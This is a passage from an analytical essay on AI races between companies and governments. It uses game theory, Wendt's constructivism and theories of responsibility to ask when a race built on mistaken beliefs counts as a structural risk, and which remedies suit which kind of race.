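Later writers applied the idea to AI races but classified them in different ways. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) calls the race itself a systemic risk, because competition between companies and countries compromises safety in ways that nobody can trace to individual actions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, also treats competitive dynamics as a risk in their own right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead treats races as amplifying other risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure, in which companies do not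 pay for all the harm they cause and may lose ground to rivals if they spend heavily on preventing it.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is mainly a perspective on risk, not a category of it. Accidents and misuse can also have structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The post defines structural causes as incentives that make even competent, well-intentioned actors more likely to do something harmful. That definition easily covers a true prisoner's dilemma but is harder to apply to a mistaken race, because an actor that has badly misjudged its own payoffs may not seem competent.

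### Whose payoffs count?

Game theory allows a more exact definition of structural risk as a situation in which actors without malice settle in an equilibrium that they all like less than another available outcome. A mutual race fits this definition if, for each player, P is at least as high as S, so that neither gains by holding back alone, and R is higher than P, so that both would be better off if both held back. Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts meet both conditions, while a deadlock fails the second. Either condition can hold for the payoffs the players believe they face but fail for the actual payoffs, or the reverse.

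| Mistake | Is the race an equilibrium? | Do both prefer mutual restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Both put the cost of rushing at 1 when it is 3 | Believed: yes. Actual: yes | Believed: yes. Actual: yes |
| Both think a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, when it is ten times as bad | Believed: yes. Actual: no | Believed: yes. Actual: yes |
| Each side expects to win, though their chances are even | Believed: yes. Actual: yes | Believed: no. Actual: yes |

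The top row uses the earlier numbers from Abraham and colleagues' model. The players think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but they are in a stag hunt. The mistake makes no difference here because a mutual race is an equilibrium in both games.

The middle row uses the winner-takes-all example from Roussel and colleagues. In that example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe win is good, so holding back is the better choice even against a racing rival. The race is stable only because of the false belief.

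The bottom row resembles a bet described in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014). Joe was 90 percent sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Bob was 90 percent sure that it did not. They bet $100, although they would have to cut the pillow open to find out and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, so both wanted the bet, but together they were certain to lose $50. Mongin argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) that such agreement should carry less weight because the people want the same thing for conflicting reasons.

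Two governments could bet on a race in the same way. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −10, doom −90 and a mutual halt 0, and that both put the chance of doom at 2 percent. If each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects a mutual race to be worth

0.98 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) − 0.02 × 90 = 4.08.

Both sides therefore prefer the race to a halt, as in a deadlock. If their chances are actually even, each gets −1.8 and would have been better off with a halt. If one side is right that it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it gets 4.08 and the other gets −7.68. The weaker side would then do better by offering a concession worth, say, 5 in return for a halt. Whoever is right about the odds, some deal to halt the race would leave both sides better off.

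Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a stricter standard for saying that a change benefits everyone. There must be a single belief that would make everyone want the change if they all held it. No single belief about the odds could make both governments want this race. But the standard does not catch an error that both share, and Gilboa and colleagues point out that once we admit each person may be wrong, it is hard to rule out that they are all wrong. If both governments wrongly believed that AI was safe and would enrich even the loser, that belief could justify the race to both.

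It seems best to judge the equilibrium by believed payoffs, because people act on those, and the harm by actual payoffs, because those determine whether everyone could have done better. All the races in the table then count as structural. Someone with a stricter standard could object to including the race in the middle row, since the players race only because of their own mistake.

### Is it only an error?

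There is a good case that a race resting on mistaken beliefs is not a structural risk. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) traces structural risk to the rules and structures that govern actors' incentives. If racing brings no net benefit, a well-informed actor has no incentive to race, and the problem is someone's judgement. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* names malintent, incompetence and incentives as the causes of harm, often in combination. A misjudged payoff looks most like incompetence.

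Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012), in slides that share their paper's title, likewise separate "incentive distortions" from "belief distortions" as causes of the Great Recession. Learning the true odds gives a bank a reason to stop gambling if it gambles because it overestimates house prices, but not if it gambles because the government will cover its losses.

On this view, correcting the players' beliefs would end a race that rests on mistakes, and calling the race structural distracts people from correcting them. This is right when a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the players think, since either government would hold back once it learned the truth, whatever its rival did. But if both governments underestimate how much they lose by rushing, each would still need to trust the other after learning the truth, and a government that reads a private report on the danger doesn't learn from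 it what its rival has read.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, too, allowed structure to include mistaken perceptions. They wanted analysts to ask whether a technology leads to misunderstanding, and whether it makes competition *appear* more winner-takes-all. AI may do both. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong, so rivals are likely to judge the balance of power differently. If a technology leads even careful people into error, blaming their individual incompetence misses the common cause. This argument has limits, though, because American agencies also badly misjudged the number of Soviet missiles, which are easy to count once found.

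### Can a belief be part of the structure?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt gave a more fundamental reason to include beliefs. In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), a reply to the neorealist John Mearsheimer, he wrote that neorealists think the structure of world politics is only the distribution of material power. Wendt thought it also included shared knowledge and the practices that sustain that knowledge. In his example, five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones do, because Americans and Britons regard each other as friends. He saw a security dilemma as itself a social structure, made up of shared understandings that lead states to assume the worst about one another.

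A race that rests on mistaken beliefs is real in the sense that no individual can end it by changing their own mind. An American official who privately decides that China is not racing to AGI still has to deal with colleagues, companies and perhaps a Chinese government that act as though a race were under way. Even if the official is right, racing is still the better choice for their country if it would match restraint but expects its rival to race.

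However, Wendt did not think that sharing a belief makes it true. He mentioned Montezuma, who disastrously mistook the Spanish for gods. Wendt used "shared knowledge" to mean whatever people jointly take for granted, including their mistakes. Beliefs about who is an enemy can be self-fulfilling, unlike beliefs about whether an AI system will obey its makers. If every government agreed that rushing was safe, each would feel more pressure to rush, but the systems would be no safer.

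Wendt's argument shows that a shared false belief can help keep a race going. It applies less well to a mistake that only one government makes, at least until rivals notice it and have to plan around it.

Wendt also did not think that structure excuses leaders. He thought their responsibilities depended on how much "slack" a structure contains, meaning how far someone can depart from it without being destroyed. In his view, it would be irresponsible for those in charge of national security to attempt change if it is impossible, but also to keep a destructive order going if change is possible.

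### Who is to blame for a false belief?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "structural" implies no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That implication would be misleading if a company had invented the threat that started a race.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows that people who act under pressure can still be at fault. One of Uber's self-driving cars detected a person early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the case to show how incentives can contribute to an apparent accident. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* objected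 to calling it just an accident, because the engineers must have realised that they were probably making the cars less safe. The pressure explains why they were tempted, but it does not show that they had no choice.

Another comment there lists the grades of fault that lawyers distinguish, which also fit people who spread false claims about a rival:

| Grade | How it might apply to a false claim about a rival |
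|---|---|
| Intent | The speaker wants to start a race |
| Oblique intent | The speaker wants only a contract, but knows that a race will follow |
| Recklessness | The speaker knows that a race might follow and makes the claim anyway |
| Negligence | The speaker should have seen the danger, but did not check or think |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected the speaker to know |

The same grades apply to people who accept the claim. An official who never asks for readily available evidence is negligent, while one who studies it carefully and still reaches the wrong conclusion may not be at fault. We should expect more care when more is at stake, so a head of government has less excuse than a newspaper reader.

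Philosophers have debated a similar question about injustice. Iris Marion Young described a woman, Sandy, who faces losing her home although everyone she deals with has acted decently and legally. According to the Blog of the APA's *State mediated structural injustice* (2025), Young thought it hard to assign "backward-looking" responsibility in such a case, because no person, company or law stands out as a major cause. Goodin and Barry (2021), in *Responsibility for structural injustice*, say Young held people responsible mainly for remedying an injustice rather than for creating it.

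Maeve McKeown thinks this lets powerful people off too lightly. She distinguishes pure structural injustice, which nobody intends, from avoidable injustice, which the powerful could relieve but do not, and deliberate injustice, which they keep going because they benefit. She argues in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* that structures influence people's choices without determining them, and that powerful agents have more "elbow room" than others. A small AI company that depends on its next product has little elbow room, while the US government has a great deal. If the government could end a race between American companies and does not, that race is avoidable in her sense.

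The source of a mistaken belief determines who is to blame for it, but not whether the race is structural now. Suppose a contractor lies about a foreign weapons programme, both countries arm, and the contractor then confesses. The contractor is to blame for starting the race, but each country may still have good reason to fear the other's new weapons.

### Two tests

One way to test whether a race is structural is to imagine replacing an actor with another reasonable one in the same position. If the outcome would be the same, the original actor is probably not the main cause. Hospitals use a similar test. In a guide from EPUT, an English health service trust, the test is whether colleagues with comparable experience and qualifications would have behaved the same way in similar circumstances. If they would, singling out the individual is unlikely to be appropriate.

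Haslanger (2015) explains the logic in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give only one A, and Mary gets it because she writes the best exam. If Mary had not taken the course, somebody else would have got the A. Her work explains why she got it, but there was only one A because of the teacher's rule.

The imagined replacement should have the same evidence as the original actor, not the same beliefs. Almost any leader convinced that a rival was about to win everything would race, so giving the replacement that belief would not test whether the belief was reasonable.

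A second test is to imagine correcting only one actor's false belief. Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one member, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it. Likewise, in a race between two governments, if correcting one government's belief would not change the race but correcting both might end it, the problem lies in how their beliefs interact.

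### Four mistaken races

Suppose that in the model by Abraham and colleagues, the cost of rushing is 1 and first place is worth 4 more than second, but both countries think it is worth 8 more. Before subtracting the cost, racing alone then gains a country 0.8, not the 1.6 it expects, so the countries are in a stag hunt but believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If one of them learns this, it becomes willing to hold back if its rival does, but the rival is still racing, and the country would lose 0.8 by holding back alone. A wiser leader in the same position would face the same choice. Even if both countries learn the truth, each has to be more than 80 percent sure that the other will hold back. This race is therefore structural by both tests, although it began with an error.

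If each side misjudges the other's aims, correcting one of them does not immediately help. A government that learns its rival would match restraint still knows that the rival expects it to race, though it can try to change that expectation. In the late 1980s, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reassessed Western intentions and adopted policies to reassure the West. Wendt accepted that Soviet nuclear weapons gave Gorbachev a margin of safety, but thought that another leader might have responded to the country's decline more aggressively. If so, replacing the leader could have changed the outcome, which means the Cold War left leaders some room to affect it.

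Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a related reason for restraint in AI: a state that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary or that mutual restraint is impossible. They are more confident that racing changes a rival's perceived incentives than that it changes the actual ones. This kind of race is structural at any given moment, but a government secure enough to take a risk may be able to end it over time.

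When **only one side is mistaken**, the answer differs for each side. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a confident country and a worried one, the worried country is right about the danger. Any reasonable government in its position would race too, so its part in the race is structural. The confident country races because of its own error, and correcting that error could end the race if the two countries then trusted each other enough. The confident government is at fault if the evidence was clear enough that a reasonable government in its place would have read it correctly. If the evidence was ambiguous, another government might have made the same mistake, so the confident government needs better information but may not deserve blame.

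Finally, **an interested party may have spread the belief**. If several others stood to gain from the same claim, removing one lobbyist would make little difference, and the incentive to exaggerate is structural too. For example, many Americans with different aims have used the supposed race with China to support their requests. That does not excuse anyone who lied. Correcting the government that believed the claim may be enough if its rival has not yet reacted. But if the rival has begun to race in response, the claim may have become true, and exposing the liar will not end the race.

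### Which remedy fits which race?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought new norms and institutions for AI would need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them, and credible punishment for crossing them. Which of these matters most depends on what keeps a particular race going.

| What keeps the race going | Main remedy | Why other remedies may fail |
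|---|---|---|
| A real prisoner's dilemma | Enforcement, or a change in the payoffs | Accurate information confirms that racing pays |
| A stag hunt with distrust | Verification and assurance | A report on the danger does not show what the rival will do |
| A false belief | Evidence that both sides accept | Governments that wrongly think they gain from a race will not sign a treaty |
| Deliberate deception | Accountability, as well as correction | The deceiver can invent another threat after the first correction |

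The American defence official Bob Work, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, said the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an operational advantage from their speed. Taken literally, this is how a player in a stag hunt reasons, and reliable inspections could reassure such a player. But if the United States would adopt the weapons whatever its rivals did, inspecting those rivals would not stop it.

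A government that can fine its own companies can restrain them even if it is wrong about why they are racing. A large enough fine makes restraint the better choice for a company in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock, whether or not the company is right about the danger. Understanding the reasons for a race matters more when the racers are the United States and China, because nobody can fine either country.

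Providing evidence usually takes fewer resources than enforcement, but it can do harm by correcting an exaggerated fear if only that fear keeps two countries from racing. A false belief is therefore a safety problem only when it makes racing more likely or restraint harder to agree on.

A race may have several causes at once. Two governments might overrate the prize because lobbyists misled them, and still distrust each other after learning the truth. They would first need evidence of the prize's real value, because neither would negotiate seriously while it thought racing was worthwhile. Then they would need inspections to check on each other. Punishing the lobbyists might prevent similar deception later, but it would not reassure either government about its rival.

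### Does the label cover every shared error?

Sharing a mistake does not make it structural, even if structure includes beliefs. Critics may say that it would, and that the word would then no longer explain anything. But suppose two AI companies use the same faulty formula in a safety test. Each can fix its own test as soon as someone points out the fault, whatever the other does, because neither company's error gives the other a reason to persist.

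Haslanger illustrates this difference with dog treats. If a treat is inside a ball that rolls into a gully, the ball's movement explains where the treat ends up. If someone throws a loose handful of treats, the fact that one treat was part of the handful explains almost nothing about where it lands, because the treats do not constrain one another. A false belief is part of a structure only if it constrains people in a similar way, giving each a reason to keep racing because of what the others believe or do.

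By this standard, the race in which both governments underestimate a catastrophe tenfold results from error rather than structure, because either government would stop if it learned the truth, whatever the other did. The race still met the formal definition when we judged the equilibrium by believed payoffs, so that definition is too broad by itself, and the correction test narrows it.

The boundary is still vague, since a belief can constrain people a little or a lot, but evidence can count against the narrower claim. Suppose a new government read the same intelligence as its predecessor and stopped racing, and its rival then stopped too. That would be good evidence that the race had depended on the previous leaders and not on the situation they faced.
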